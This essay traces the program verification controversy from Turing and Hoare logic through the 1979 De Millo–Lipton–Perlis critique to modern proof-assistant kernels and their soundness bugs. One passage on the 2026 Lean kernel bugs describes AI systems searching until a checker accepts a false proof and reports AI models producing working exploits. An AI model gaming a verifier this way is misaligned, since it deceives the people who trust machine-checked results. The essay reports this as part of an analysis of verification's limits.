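# The program verification controversy of the 1970s to 1990s and what it implies for claims of provably safe AI

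## What is a proof that a program is correct?

The program verification controversy was a dispute among computer scientists and philosophers about whether anyone can prove a computer program correct, and what such a proof would be worth. It lasted from 1977 into the early 1990s. Program verification means proving by logic that a program meets a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must do. Advocates held that such proofs were a sound basis for trusting software. Critics disagreed, some because of how mathematicians come to believe a theorem and others because a machine differs from a theorem.

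Both sides were arguing about one technique, whose main principles had been worked out by 1969. It is simple enough to show in full on a very small program.

### From Turing to Hoare

Alan Turing presented an early proof of a program on 24 June 1949, in his paper "Checking a large routine". He spoke at the inaugural conference of the EDSAC, an early computer at Cambridge, according to the Turing Digital Archive's *AMT/B/8*. *How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021) reproduces the text.

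Turing began by comparing a program to a long sum of four-digit numbers. Because of the carries, a checker has to work through the sum in one sitting, but if the total of each column is also written down, the columns can be checked separately and in any order. Turing wanted programmers to give the same help by writing down assertions, which are statements about what the machine's store contains at chosen points in the program, so that the checker could confirm one small step at a time. His example computed the factorial of n (the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n) on a machine that could add but not multiply. He also asked the programmer to name a quantity that keeps decreasing, so that the checker could be sure the program stops. He mentioned in passing that his check ignored the machine's requirement that the answer be smaller than 2⁴⁰, a limit that the factorial of 15 already exceeds.

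In 1962 John McCarthy's *Towards a Mathematical Science of Computation* proposed a science in which people could deduce the properties of programs from basic assumptions, much as they deduce the orbits of the planets from Newton's laws. In 1966 Peter Naur gave a proof of a program that finds the greatest number in a list. He used assertions, which he called snapshots, but *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* (Apt and Olderog, 2019) points out that he had no proof rules for them.

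In 1967, Robert Floyd gave rules for proving a program correct. He drew the program as a flowchart, attached an assertion to each arrow, and stated exactly what had to be true for one assertion to follow from another across a test or a change of value. Floyd credited the underlying ideas to Saul Gorn and Alan Perlis. Perlis became one of the critics of program verification ten years later.

Floyd's method dealt mainly with flowcharts, but programmers mostly write text. In 1969 Tony Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* restated the method as a short list of axioms and rules for program text. Computer scientists now call this system Hoare logic.

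### Triples and rules

The basic unit of Hoare logic is the Hoare triple, which people now write as {P} S {Q}. S is a program or a piece of one. P is the precondition, an assertion about the values of the variables before S starts. Q is the postcondition, an assertion about their values after S finishes. The triple means that if P is true when S starts, Q will be true when S finishes.

Four rules are enough for simple programs:

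- The assignment axiom works backwards. To find what must be true before "x := e" (give x the value of e) so that Q is true afterwards, replace every x in Q by e. For r ≤ 10 to hold after r := r + 1, r + 1 ≤ 10 must hold before it.
- Under the rule of consequence, a prover may replace a precondition by any statement that implies it, and a postcondition by any statement that follows from it.
- The rule of composition joins two pieces of program. From {P} S₁ {R} and {R} S₂ {Q} it follows that {P} S₁; S₂ {Q}.
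- The rule of iteration deals with loops. From {P and B} S {P} it follows that {P} while B do S {P and not B}.

In the last rule, P is a loop invariant, a statement that is true before a loop starts and after every pass through it. If one pass of S preserves P, then any number of passes will, including none. The loop ends only when the test B fails, so "not B" is also true then.

### Hoare's example: division by repeated subtraction

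Hoare demonstrated the rules on a program that divides x by y, where all the numbers are whole and none is negative. It finds the quotient q and the remainder r by subtracting y again and again:

```
r := x; q := 0;
while y ≤ r do (r := r − y; q := q + 1)
```

With x = 17 and y = 5 the run looks like this:

| Point in the run | r | q | r + y·q | Is y ≤ r? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 17 | 0 | 17 + 0 = 17 | yes |
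| After pass 1 | 12 | 1 | 12 + 5 = 17 | yes |
| After pass 2 | 7 | 2 | 7 + 10 = 17 | yes |
| After pass 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 + 15 = 17 | no, so stop |

The answer is 3, remainder 2. The total r + y·q is 17 in every row, so x = r + y·q is a loop invariant, at least on this run. An invariant only has to be true before the loop and after each complete pass, so it doesn't matter that this one is false in the middle of each pass. After the first r := r − y, for example, r is 12 and q is still 0, so the total is 12.

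The table covers one pair of inputs. To cover every pair, Hoare wrote a formal proof, that is, a proof in which every step follows a fixed rule and a machine could check it. It has twelve lines:

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | true implies x = x + y·0 | arithmetic |
| 2 | {x = x + y·0} r := x {x = r + y·0} | assignment |
| 3 | {x = r + y·0} q := 0 {x = r + y·q} | assignment |
| 4 | {true} r := x {x = r + y·0} | consequence, from 1 and 2 |
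| 5 | {true} r := x; q := 0 {x = r + y·q} | composition, from 4 and 3 |
| 6 | x = r + y·q and y ≤ r implies x = (r − y) + y·(q + 1) | arithmetic |
| 7 | {x = (r − y) + y·(q + 1)} r := r − y {x = r + y·(q + 1)} | assignment |
| 8 | {x = r + y·(q + 1)} q := q + 1 {x = r + y·q} | assignment |
| 9 | {x = (r − y) + y·(q + 1)} r := r − y; q := q + 1 {x = r + y·q} | composition, from 7 and 8 |
| 10 | {x = r + y·q and y ≤ r} r := r − y; q := q + 1 {x = r + y·q} | consequence, from 6 and 9 |
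| 11 | {x = r + y·q} the whole loop {not y ≤ r, and x = r + y·q} | iteration, from 10 |
| 12 | {true} the whole program {not y ≤ r, and x = r + y·q} | composition, from 5 and 11 |

The precondition "true" in line 12 means that the program needs no special starting conditions. Lines 1 to 5 show that the invariant holds when the loop begins, and lines 6 to 10 show that each pass preserves it. The only substantial algebra is in line 6. Multiplying out y·(q + 1) gives y·q + y, and the extra y cancels the one that the program has just subtracted. This cancellation requires y ≤ r, because r − y would otherwise be negative and the proof uses no negative numbers. Line 12 is the theorem that when the program finishes, the remainder is smaller than the divisor, and x equals the quotient times the divisor plus the remainder.

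Hoare admitted that formal proofs like this one are "excessively tedious". It takes twelve lines to cover a program with only four assignments and one loop. Most of those lines are routine. The hard part is thinking of the invariant, a step that Apt and Olderog call essential to the proof.

Once somebody has supplied the invariant, a computer can take over much of the rest by working out the verification conditions. These are ordinary formulas, with no program text left in them, that must all be true for the proof to go through. The division program has three:

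- On entry to the loop, x = x + y·0.
- For each pass, if x = r + y·q and y ≤ r, then x = (r − y) + y·(q + 1).
- On leaving the loop, if x = r + y·q and y ≤ r is false, then r < y and x = r + y·q.

In *Program Verification*, a survey from the mid-1980s, Boyer and Moore credit J. C. King, a student of Floyd's, with the first system that mechanised this. When they wrote, the largest program verified by machine was a communications interface to a computer network, with more than 4,200 lines of code. Its proof needed about 2,600 verification conditions.

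### When the divisor is zero

Line 12 allows y = 0. Suppose x is 17 and y is 0. The test 0 ≤ 17 succeeds, and the program subtracts 0 from r and adds 1 to q. Since r is still 17, the test succeeds again on every pass and the loop never ends. The invariant holds on every pass, since 17 = 17 + 0·q whatever q is. The theorem is also still true, because it only concerns the state in which the program finishes, and this run never finishes.

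Computer scientists call such a result partial correctness, which means that if the program terminates, its answer meets the specification. Total correctness adds that the program terminates whenever the precondition holds. Hoare listed the lack of any basis for proving termination among the deficiencies of his axioms, and he described the division theorem as necessary but not sufficient for correctness.

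Apt and Olderog fix this by assuming y > 0 at the start and adding r ≥ 0 and y > 0 to the invariant. Each pass then reduces r by at least 1, and r cannot fall below 0, so the loop has to stop. In the run above, r went 17, 12, 7, 2. Here r is Turing's decreasing quantity, now called a termination function.

Floyd had published his own division example two years before Hoare, and as Leroy shows, he did require a positive divisor. Filliâtre's *Euclidean division*, a version of Hoare's program for the verification tool Why3, also requires one. There the programmer declares r as the decreasing quantity, and the proof covers termination too. No debugging procedure can infallibly detect endless loops in every program, as McCarthy reminded his audience in 1962.

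### What the theorem is about

Line 12 is a theorem about a program text under stated rules. The twelve lines include nothing about the compiler, which translates that text into instructions for a particular machine, or the chip that carries out those instructions. Hoare himself said that the proof applies provided that the implementation of the language conforms to the axioms. He thought that people might in time prove this too, for the compiler and for the circuits.

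A computer can only hold numbers up to a certain size, and designs differ in how they treat larger results. A machine may produce no result and leave the program unfinished, keep the largest number it can hold, or wrap round to zero. Hoare chose nine axioms of arithmetic that are true under all three treatments, so the division theorem does not depend on which one a machine uses. Turing had left the corresponding limit out of his check.

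The theorem covers what the user wants only as far as somebody has written it into the specification, and it is easy to leave something out. For example, a program that sets x, r and q all to 0 satisfies Hoare's postcondition for any positive y, because 0 is less than y and 0 = 0 + y·0, but it divides nothing. The postcondition does not require x to keep its starting value, though any user would assume that it does. Giving the starting value its own name and writing the postcondition in terms of it fixes this, but a person has to notice the gap first.

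The advocates knew about these limits. *The Present State of Mathematical Theory of Computation*, a 1973 text in McCarthy's files, notes that verifying a program may require knowledge of the world outside the computer. *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (McCarthy, 1989) gives a fuller list of what could still be wrong after a proof. The machine may fail or its manual may misdescribe it, the compiler or proof checker may be incorrect, and the specification may not describe what the customer wanted. McCarthy treated these as practical risks that further work could reduce, while some critics would treat them as reasons why verification could not deliver what its name suggested.

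### What the advocates wanted

Advocates of program proofs wanted to change how programmers convince themselves that a program works. In the 1960s, as now, programmers mostly ran it on sample cases and fixed whatever went wrong. Hoare wrote that testing often took more than half the time spent on a programming project.

McCarthy wrote in 1962, "Instead of debugging a program, one should prove that it meets its specifications." He proposed that a computer program should then check the proof. Critics would later ask who was going to read such proofs, but McCarthy recalled in 1989 that advocates had expected from the beginning that the proofs would be too long and dull for people to check by hand. Proof assistants later did this checking. People or programs build formal proofs in this software, and it checks them.

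McCarthy argued that testing can almost never be completed. His 1985 draft *Debug Proofs Instead of Programs* compared trying a program on examples to verifying a theorem by substituting numbers. The comparison is fair for the division program. If x and y are each 32 bits long, there are 2⁶⁴ pairs of inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take more than 580 years. The twelve-line proof covers every pair at once, but it leaves open whether the program terminates. A tester who happened to try y = 0 would soon have suspected the endless loop.

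Hoare wrote that proving programs correct would be difficult even for very good programmers, and perhaps feasible only for quite simple designs. He still recommended it because the damage caused by errors was growing, and in some programs, such as those that control spacecraft or aeroplanes, it was almost incalculable.

### Timeline of the dispute

The dates from 1979 onwards follow the University at Buffalo's *Can Programs Be Verified?*, a course bibliography by William Rapaport.

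- **1977:** DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis argued in a conference paper that verification was bound to fail in its main purpose, which was to raise people's confidence in a particular piece of software.
- **1979:** A fuller version, by De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, appeared in *Communications of the ACM*, the journal that had carried Hoare's axioms ten years before.
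- **1985:** Brian Cantwell Smith published *Limits of Correctness in Computers*, on the gap between the world and the models of it on which programs depend.
- **1988:** The philosopher James Fetzer published *Program Verification: The Very Idea* in the same journal. He denied that a proof could guarantee the behaviour of a physical machine.
- **1989:** Ten computer scientists signed a letter of protest to the editor, and further letters and replies ran until the summer. McCarthy drafted his own answer to both papers and complained that neither had looked closely at the verification literature. Avra Cohn published *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*.
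- **1992:** Donald MacKenzie published *Computers, Formal Proofs, and the Law Courts*, which dealt with a legal dispute over the claim that a microprocessor was proven correct.
- **1993:** Timothy Colburn, Fetzer and Terry Rankin collected the main papers, from McCarthy's of 1962 onwards, in a single volume.

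## Why did critics argue in 1979 that program proofs could not earn belief?

In January 1977 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis presented their case against program verification at a conference in Los Angeles. Lipton (2021) recalls in *Thursday—June 17th—A Debate on Program Correctness* that they were responding to a view common at the time, that people should prove programs correct the way mathematicians prove that there are infinitely many primes. The three critics thought supporters of this view had misunderstood how mathematicians come to believe a theorem.

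Their main argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Mathematicians believe a theorem only after colleagues have read its proof, restated it in their own terms, generalised it and used it.
2. A proof that has not been through this process gives nobody a good reason for confidence.
3. Proofs of real programs cannot go through it, because they are long and shallow and nobody will read them.
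4. Proving a program correct therefore cannot raise anyone's confidence in it.

In the fuller May 1979 version of their paper, De Millo and colleagues also argued that proofs of small algorithms do not add up to a proof of a large system, and that a proof does not carry over when the program changes. More briefly, they worried that a program's requirements start out informal and that people who think a program cannot fail may leave out its safeguards.

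Edsger Dijkstra, who had written many papers on proving programs, attacked the 1977 version in a note, *A political pamphlet from the Middle Ages*. In November 1979 the journal printed eleven letters in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*. Nine broadly agreed with the critics, and the other two came from Leslie Lamport and W. D. Maurer, who both worked on verification. Among the nine, Pomerantz, who managed computing for a business, thanked the critics for explaining why he need not look for formal proofs of his programs. Glazer called the article the best he had read in a computer publication.

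### How mathematicians come to believe a theorem

According to De Millo and colleagues, a proof begins as a message. A mathematician explains it to a colleague at a blackboard, and rethinks it if nobody is convinced. If it convinces people, the mathematician circulates a draft and submits it to a journal, where referees read it. Reviewers examine it more slowly after publication. Readers who believe the proof work out their own versions of it. Gauss alone found at least six proofs of the law of quadratic reciprocity. Others may then generalise the theorem, rely on it in engineering, or connect it with another branch of mathematics, and each success makes the theorem more believable.

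In the 1977 version, De Millo and colleagues showed how long it can take for a proof to be believed. When Paul Cohen announced some results in set theory in 1964, very few logicians believed his proofs, which used a new technique called forcing. Others restated the technique in algebraic terms and found new uses for it. By 1976 graduate students were learning it routinely, and half of a random selection of papers in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* depended on it.

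The critics also gave examples of proofs that failed or remained in doubt:

- In 1879 Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. It stood for eleven years before Heawood found a fatal flaw.
- Britton published a 300-page proof in group theory, a branch of algebra. It had a flaw that only a very careful reader could detect, in a step that linked many intermediate results.
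- An American and a Japanese group announced contradictory results about the same homotopy group, an object that mathematicians use to study shapes. The groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's. A third group then produced a proof that supported the Americans, and the Japanese group went back to reconsider.

These examples support the claim that a published proof does not settle a question, but they are weaker evidence that the social process works well. Mathematicians took eleven years to find Kempe's mistake. In the homotopy case, two groups of motivated experts read each other's proofs closely and still could not tell which was wrong. De Millo and colleagues did not name the people involved in that case or give a reference, so their readers could not check the story.

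### Why they thought nobody would read a program proof

Important theorems are usually easy to state, and many have the form "every A is a B". A theorem about a real program is more likely to have a long list of conditions, special cases and exceptions, because the program has to handle them all. De Millo and colleagues thought that mathematicians, who have plenty of simpler theorems to read, would always choose those first.

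As evidence, the critics printed a verification condition for a fast Fourier transform program, which splits a signal into its component frequencies. The condition has five numbered assumptions and four conclusions, most of them dense with subscripts and exponents. The program was written in MADCAP, a very high-level language. Some advocates had hoped that such languages would make program proofs interesting enough to read, and the critics wanted to show that this had not happened.

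The University of Edinburgh course notes *Feedback on De Millo et al Paper* point out that this was the paper's only example from formal verification. One example shows that unreadable conditions exist, but not how common they are. The three conditions for Hoare's division program are short, and anyone who knows school algebra can follow them.

The critics also imagined a programmer who gives a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof. They gave no source for this ratio of proof to program. Dijkstra called the example a caricature. He said that scientists in the field were exchanging elegant proofs all the time, and that the critics had ruled these out simply by describing all program proofs as long and ugly. Maurer added that a verifier did not need to print the intermediate steps.

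Some advocates conceded that the proofs were long but said they were easy, since each step was a substitution that could be checked with simple algebra. De Millo and colleagues thought this made things worse, because readers work through a difficult proof to find the idea behind it, and a long chain of substitutions may not have one.

The critics did not think a computer could take over the work either. They cited a result that Albert Meyer had described in a lecture. To decide whether any formula of up to a thousand bits is true in a certain simple mathematical theory, a computer would have to fill the observable universe, even if its components were the size of a proton.

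This result has little bearing on program verification, as Dijkstra and Maurer both replied. It concerns a machine that must decide every formula up to a given length, whereas someone verifying a program has to prove only the formulas that arise from that program. Maurer compared the result to the halting problem. No method can detect endless loops in every program, but people can still prove that a particular program stops, as Apt and Olderog did for division.

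### From small algorithms to production software

Another answer advocates gave to the complaint about length was that people do read proofs of small algorithms. If a large system consists of such algorithms, its proof will be the sum of many short proofs, each of which somebody can read.

De Millo and colleagues agreed that people read proofs about algorithms, and noted that mathematicians had written such proofs long before computers existed. But they denied that production software, the kind that sends real bills or sells real tickets, consists of algorithms. By one estimate, more than half of the code in such a system handles user interfaces and error messages. An algorithm's specification is short and may stay the same for centuries, while a real system's can be as long as the system itself and may change every day. The French National Railroad's payroll, for example, had more than 3,000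 pay rates, including different rates for travelling uphill and downhill.

Every programmer knows that changing one line of a program, or even one bit, can ruin it in ways nobody predicted. The critics concluded from this that there was no reason to expect a proof of one version to apply to another, even if only one line differed. They also saw no point in reading somebody else's proof, because it would contain nothing a reader could borrow.

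Maurer considered this one of the paper's most important mistakes. When a careful programmer changes one correct program into another, most of the old proof remains valid. No proof should carry over after an arbitrary alteration, because the result is usually an incorrect program.

This works because of preconditions and postconditions. Suppose a payroll program uses Hoare's division program as a subroutine, a separate piece of code that other parts of a program can call. The proof of the payroll program relies only on the subroutine's precondition and postcondition. If somebody replaces repeated subtraction with a faster method, they have to prove that the new code meets the same two conditions, but they don't have to change the payroll proof. A program with a main part and n subroutines therefore needs n + 1 proofs. Maurer admitted that researchers had established this only for simple ways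 of passing data to a subroutine, and that other ways could cause trouble.

In reply to the letters, the critics repeated that software has no continuity that would make scaling up sensible. They did not discuss the point about subroutines.

Maurer's method saves the most work when the specification stays the same. If users ask for something different, the postcondition may change, and somebody then has to re-examine every proof that relied on it. In a letter agreeing with the critics, Hill, who worked with statistical software, cited a survey of 69 data-processing organisations. On average, they spent 48% of their staff hours maintaining and enhancing existing programs. Enhancements for users took 40% of that time, while emergency fixes and routine debugging took 17%. Much of this work therefore changed what the programs were supposed to do.

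The critics were wrong to say that nothing carries over from one version to the next, but their worry about cost was justified. Maurer himself offered, for about $10,000, to prove a two-page program that writes cheques, and admitted that this was not cost-effective.

Lienhard, who worked at a research laboratory in Switzerland, agreed with the critics that formal verification did not work, but he objected to their picture of real software. He thought that programming with patches and hourly changes to the specification was just as unrealistic. He recommended building large systems from well-structured modules, a design that also suits Maurer's method.

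### What they recommended instead

De Millo and colleagues wanted programmers to aim for reliability rather than perfection. As the 1977 version explains, engineers estimate the limits at which a bridge would fail and use other design criteria to keep those limits well above the conditions they expect, rather than deducing by logic that it will stand. They also restrict how much of a design is new.

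Programmers could follow their example by reusing designs. If many people use a general component, they will find its faults, and every program that relies on it will benefit. Working in teams would expose code to more readers. Where possible, people should judge a program by its results. The critics cited SYNCHEM, a program for synthesising organic chemicals. If it synthesised a chemical, it worked, and they could not see how a proof would improve on that standard.

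De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had been more hopeful about proofs in 1977, when they suggested that informal proofs of software might succeed if combined with engineering methods, especially if people wrote the proofs at a higher level than the program text so that others could reuse the ideas. Their 1979 paper left out most of this optimism, though they still saw benefits in holding programs to the same standard as ordinary mathematical proofs.

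Lamport proposed in a letter to the journal that authors submitting algorithms should have to convince readers that their programs were correct, as mathematicians do with their theorems. The issue with the critics' article also contained the rules for submitting algorithms to its publisher, the Association for Computing Machinery. These rules covered indentation and comments and called for test cases that exercised a program's main features, but they did not call for any argument that the program was correct. Lamport wanted readable arguments about short programs, so the critics' case gave no reason to refuse.

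Few people seem to have noticed the proposal. In a later note on his *Letter to the Editor* (1979), Lamport complains that the journal published it as a rebuttal. He also says the critics had compared a reasonable engineering approach with a view of verification that only its most naive supporters held, although he admits there were quite a few such supporters.

In their response, the critics asked for objective evidence that verification was as effective as ad hoc testing. They said that nobody had produced any, and that the only testimonials came from people who did verification. This was a fair demand, and neither Dijkstra nor Maurer had offered any measurements. But the critics had not measured the benefits of reuse or team programming either.

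### Does acceptance justify belief?

De Millo and colleagues wrote that a proof "by itself is nothing" until it has been through the social process. This could mean that acceptance justifies a theorem, so mathematicians are right to believe it because enough of them do. It could also mean that acceptance is only evidence that the theorem is justified. Colleagues often find mistakes, so a proof they have studied and still believe is more likely to be sound.

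Van den Bos, another sympathetic letter writer, was uneasy about the idea that a social forum decides the fate of scientific theories. He thought it would put astrology on the same level as normal science. The critics replied that scientific theories should be tested against reality, so acceptance is not enough. Lamport made a similar complaint about mathematics, writing that a general election cannot decide whether a theorem is correct.

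Kempe's proof shows that acceptance does not create justification, because the proof was flawed even while mathematicians accepted it. Heawood found the flaw in 1890 by examining the reasoning. De Millo and colleagues themselves said that when mathematicians accept a theorem, they think that somebody could in principle derive it by formal logic. On that view, acceptance is evidence that such a derivation exists.

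In "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs", De Millo, Lipton and Perlis said that a very long proof can at best be probably correct. They compared this with Michael Rabin's test for whether a large number is prime, which has a very small chance of error. Dijkstra objected that the chance of error in Rabin's test is a mathematical quantity unrelated to human fallibility, while the believability of a proof depends on how carefully people have read it. Van den Bos asked what number anyone would assign to the probability that a proof is correct, and the three critics did not suggest one.

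If reading a proof matters because it finds mistakes, another method that finds them equally well should also give people confidence. Maurer used compilers as an example. Programmers used to translate their programs into machine instructions by hand, and some objected when compilers took over. By 1979 people trusted the compiler and did not read its output, and Maurer hoped they would learn to trust verifiers too. The comparison is imperfect because a faulty compiler often produces programs that visibly misbehave, whereas a verifier that wrongly approves a program may go unnoticed for a long time. The critics dismissed trust in an automatic verifier as "blind faith", but they did not consider how people might test one.

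Lipton (2019) later put more weight on understanding, arguing in *A Polemical Overreach?* that a proof must explain why something is true as well as show that it is. He compares two results about packing spheres as tightly as possible. Thomas Hales solved the problem in three dimensions, but some doubts about his proof remained, so he used formal methods to check it. Maryna Viazovska solved it in eight dimensions, and several people understood her proof within days. Within a week, she and four others had begun to adapt it to twenty-four dimensions.

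The 1979 argument was about confidence, though mathematicians may well want to learn new mathematics from a proof. An airline that buys flight software mainly wants to know that it will work, and a proof could help with that even if nobody learnt any new mathematics from it.

### Long proofs and unread proofs

Mathematicians read Britton's 300-page proof carefully enough to find its flaw, so the critics' argument does not apply to every long proof. It does apply to much ordinary mathematics. De Millo and colleagues cited an estimate that mathematicians publish 200,000 theorems a year, and said that most are ignored. Bill (2021), in *I went to the "debate" about Program Verif and the Lipton-Demillo-Perlis paper*, points out that unimportant papers may well contain errors, since nobody looks at them. A neglected theorem is in the same position as an unread program proof, and either could become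 more believable if people read it.

So it matters whether anyone would read a program proof. The critics had said that a person who ran into the hall to share one would become a social pariah. Maurer answered with a story about a colleague who could not work out why a sorting program always stops. The program sorts 100 numbers by swapping neighbours. The variable I, which holds the program's position in the list, sometimes moves forwards and sometimes backwards, so one cannot tell from I alone that the program is making progress.

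Maurer was about a mile down the interstate when he thought of the answer, and he rushed back to tell his colleague. He had realised that they should count U, the number of pairs anywhere in the list that are in the wrong order. With a little experimentation this gave the quantity 2U − I + 99, which falls on every pass:

| What happens in the pass | Change in U | Change in I | Change in 2U − I + 99 |
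|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Swap at the start of the list | −1 | +1 | −3 |
| Swap anywhere else | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The quantity is never negative while the loop is running, so it serves as Turing's decreasing quantity and the program has to stop.

The critics replied that this story supported their side. Maurer's program was eleven lines long and interesting to think about. They doubted that he would spend as long on a report writer in an accounting package, having seen such code and found it very boring. They said that number theorists regard numbers as personal friends, but that accountants do not feel the same way about the figures in a ledger.

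The comparison with accountants does not help De Millo and colleagues much. Auditors check ledgers because it is their job, whether or not they find the figures interesting. Organisations could pay people to read program proofs in the same way, at least where a mistake would be very expensive. De Millo and colleagues thought that nobody could force himself to read the proof of a real system, however high the payoff. This is probably too strong, but a bored reader checking 20,000 lines of routine algebra would probably miss some mistakes. McCarthy had wanted a computer to check the proofs, but De Millo and colleagues mention one group of advocates who saw little hope of automation soon and proposed giving the work to teams of low-level mathematicians.

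## Can machine checking replace human readers of a proof?

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that program proofs could not convince people because nobody would read them. Advocates could answer that a computer can check a formal proof of any length, because every step follows a fixed rule. People then have to trust the checker, so this answer works only if the checker is easier to trust than the proof.

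### How a small kernel checks a large proof

Proof assistants are large programs, so they have bugs. In the 1970s Robin Milner's group at Edinburgh found a way to make most of those bugs harmless. Lawrence Paulson, who later developed the proof assistant Isabelle, describes the method in *50 years of proof assistants* (2025). In the group's system, Edinburgh LCF, "theorem" is a type of data, just as "whole number" is in an ordinary programming language. Only one small part of the software, the kernel, can create data of this type, and only by applying a rule of inference to axioms or existing theorems.

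One such rule takes the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B". If other code calls the rule with "A implies B" and an unrelated theorem "C", the call produces an error. The rest of the software can store theorems and pass them around, but the programming language lets it create new ones only by calling such rules.

Line 6 of Hoare's division proof shows why this helps. A user might leave its algebra to a tactic, a small program that looks for proof steps. The tactic has to multiply out y·(q + 1) and cancel the extra y, using the kernel for each step. If a bug makes the tactic omit the condition y ≤ r, which the cancellation requires, it will request a step that no rule allows. The kernel will then return no theorem, so the bug wastes the user's time but cannot produce a false theorem.

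In Rocq and Lean, tactics build a complete proof in a small formal language, and the kernel then checks it. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) remarks that a person could have typed the same proof by hand if it were not so tedious. Users can also run a second checker, written by different people, on the finished proof.

The kernel checks that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the statement is the one somebody wanted. It would accept a proof that a program setting x, r and q all to 0 meets Hoare's postcondition for any positive y, even though the program divides nothing. Similarly, a theorem that a program sorts its input is worthless if the definition of "sorted" covers every list.

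Paulson thought unrealistic models, incorrect axioms and proofs of irrelevant properties were more serious risks than bugs in theorem provers. In a discussion with Schmalz and others on an Isabelle mailing list, he wrote that he had seen many pieces of work spoilt by these problems but none by a prover bug.

### Bugs in the checkers

Kernels have bugs. The serious ones are soundness bugs, which let the kernel accept a false statement. One is enough to let it accept any statement, because every statement follows from a contradiction.

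Developers of the proof assistant Rocq have found about one critical bug a year, in the program rather than the logic. According to *Touring the MetaCoq Project* (2021), nobody had found an inconsistency in the implemented rules in 30 years. Nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3 during its release history, but Lean 4's developers introduced some when they extended the kernel to make it faster, according to *Lean4Lean* (2024).

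On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a supposed Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or multiply it by three and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. The disproof was wrong, but Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey had written in a different programming language.

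Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, explains in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* that the two checkers had unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. Nanoda did check that part, but its own bug made it wrongly accept the expression the disproof had put there. Nanoda's bug had been public for a week and already had a fix, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof. After Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short example and reported it, the Lean developers had a fix ready in an hour.

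Three weeks later Lean's developers fixed several more faults. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) records that nanoda had also accepted the bogus proof for one of these. The developers believed that a third checker, Lean4Lean, did not have this fault. But Lean4Lean did have the July fault, because its code for handling such definitions was ported from the official kernel. A second checker therefore adds a good deal of safety, but less than it would if different checkers' faults were always unrelated.

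These bugs were hard to trigger by accident. To trigger the July bug, somebody had to send a definition straight to the kernel, bypassing the part of Lean that would have caught the error. A mathematician writing an honest proof has no reason to do that, but an AI system that keeps trying until the checker accepts something might well find such a route. OpenAI's internal models produced working exploits for some of the August faults. Paulson's experience came from users who were not trying to fool the software, so it is a weaker guide to proofs that AI systems write. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a Machine Logic post about the Collatz episode, he acknowledges that somebody might discover a monstrous new bug tomorrow.

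One response is to verify the checker. The MetaCoq researchers wrote a specification of Rocq's logic in Rocq and proved that a type-checker, the central part of the kernel, meets it. This makes an ordinary programming mistake in the type-checker much less likely, but we still have to trust the existing Rocq kernel, which checked that proof.

When machines check proofs, the social process still takes place, but people examine one program, the checker's kernel, instead of every proof. In the summer of 2026, people attacked the checkers, published what they found and repaired the faults within days. The critics of 1979 called trust in an automatic verifier "blind faith", which is a poor description of that summer. A kernel is also the kind of widely used component that those critics had recommended.

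### Formal checking and social processes together

Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009) reassessed the 1979 paper in *Social processes, program verification and all that*. They agreed that people develop proofs and programs socially and always will, but denied that formal verification conflicts with this. They thought it should make such collaboration easier.

De Millo and colleagues claimed that a formal proof of one of Ramanujan's conjectures, starting from set theory and elementary analysis, would take about 2,000 pages. Asperti and colleagues replied that nobody needs to go back to the axioms each time. Once a checker has accepted a lemma, any later proof can cite it, just as mathematicians cite earlier results.

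They also took up a suggestion by the science journalist Dana Mackenzie and others to separate two purposes of a proof, certifying that a statement is true and explaining to people why. A computer can do the certifying and leave the explaining to people. Mathematicians had begun to need this help themselves. Referees spent three years on Thomas Hales's proof about packing spheres and concluded that they believed it but could not check it thoroughly.

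They also argued, less convincingly, that people must be able to manage long formal texts, because programs are long formal texts and most of them work most of the time. But a program can work well enough for years with hundreds of faults, while a single wrong step invalidates a formal proof.

Asperti and colleagues wanted a shared library of formal mathematics. The QED manifesto of the 1990s had proposed one, with experts deciding in advance what to formalise and in which order, but its workshops stopped after 1995. Asperti and colleagues instead recommended letting anybody add material, as Wikipedia does, including people who did not use a proof assistant.

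Lean's library, Mathlib, is now a communal project, and *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs as a large, community-curated library. Contributors can build on a stranger's lemma without rereading its proof, because the kernel has checked it, but they still have to read the definitions. They tend to discover a wrong definition when they cannot prove an obvious fact about it. This process is close to the critics' own account, in which mathematicians come to believe a theorem by using and generalising it. Machine contributions can be checked in the same way. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a large mathematical collaboration, turned the output of outside theorem provers into Lean proofs, so its members did not have to trust those provers.

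So formal checking and social processes do work together, at least in mathematics. The prediction about people without a proof assistant has not come true in these two libraries, which consist of formal material.

Programs also benefit from shared libraries. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026), which verifies part of a cryptographic system, draws on Mathlib. But a library covers only what many projects have in common. Thousands of theorems may rely on one definition of a prime number, and everyone who proves one has a reason to get the definition right. Nobody outside the project would build on a specification of the French railways' payroll, so reuse would do little to expose its mistakes. The 1979 argument keeps some of its force here, although it now applies to specifications rather than proofs.

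### When AI systems write the proofs

Until recently, a person had to guide the proof assistant through any substantial proof. AI systems now do much of this work, and researchers test them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems.

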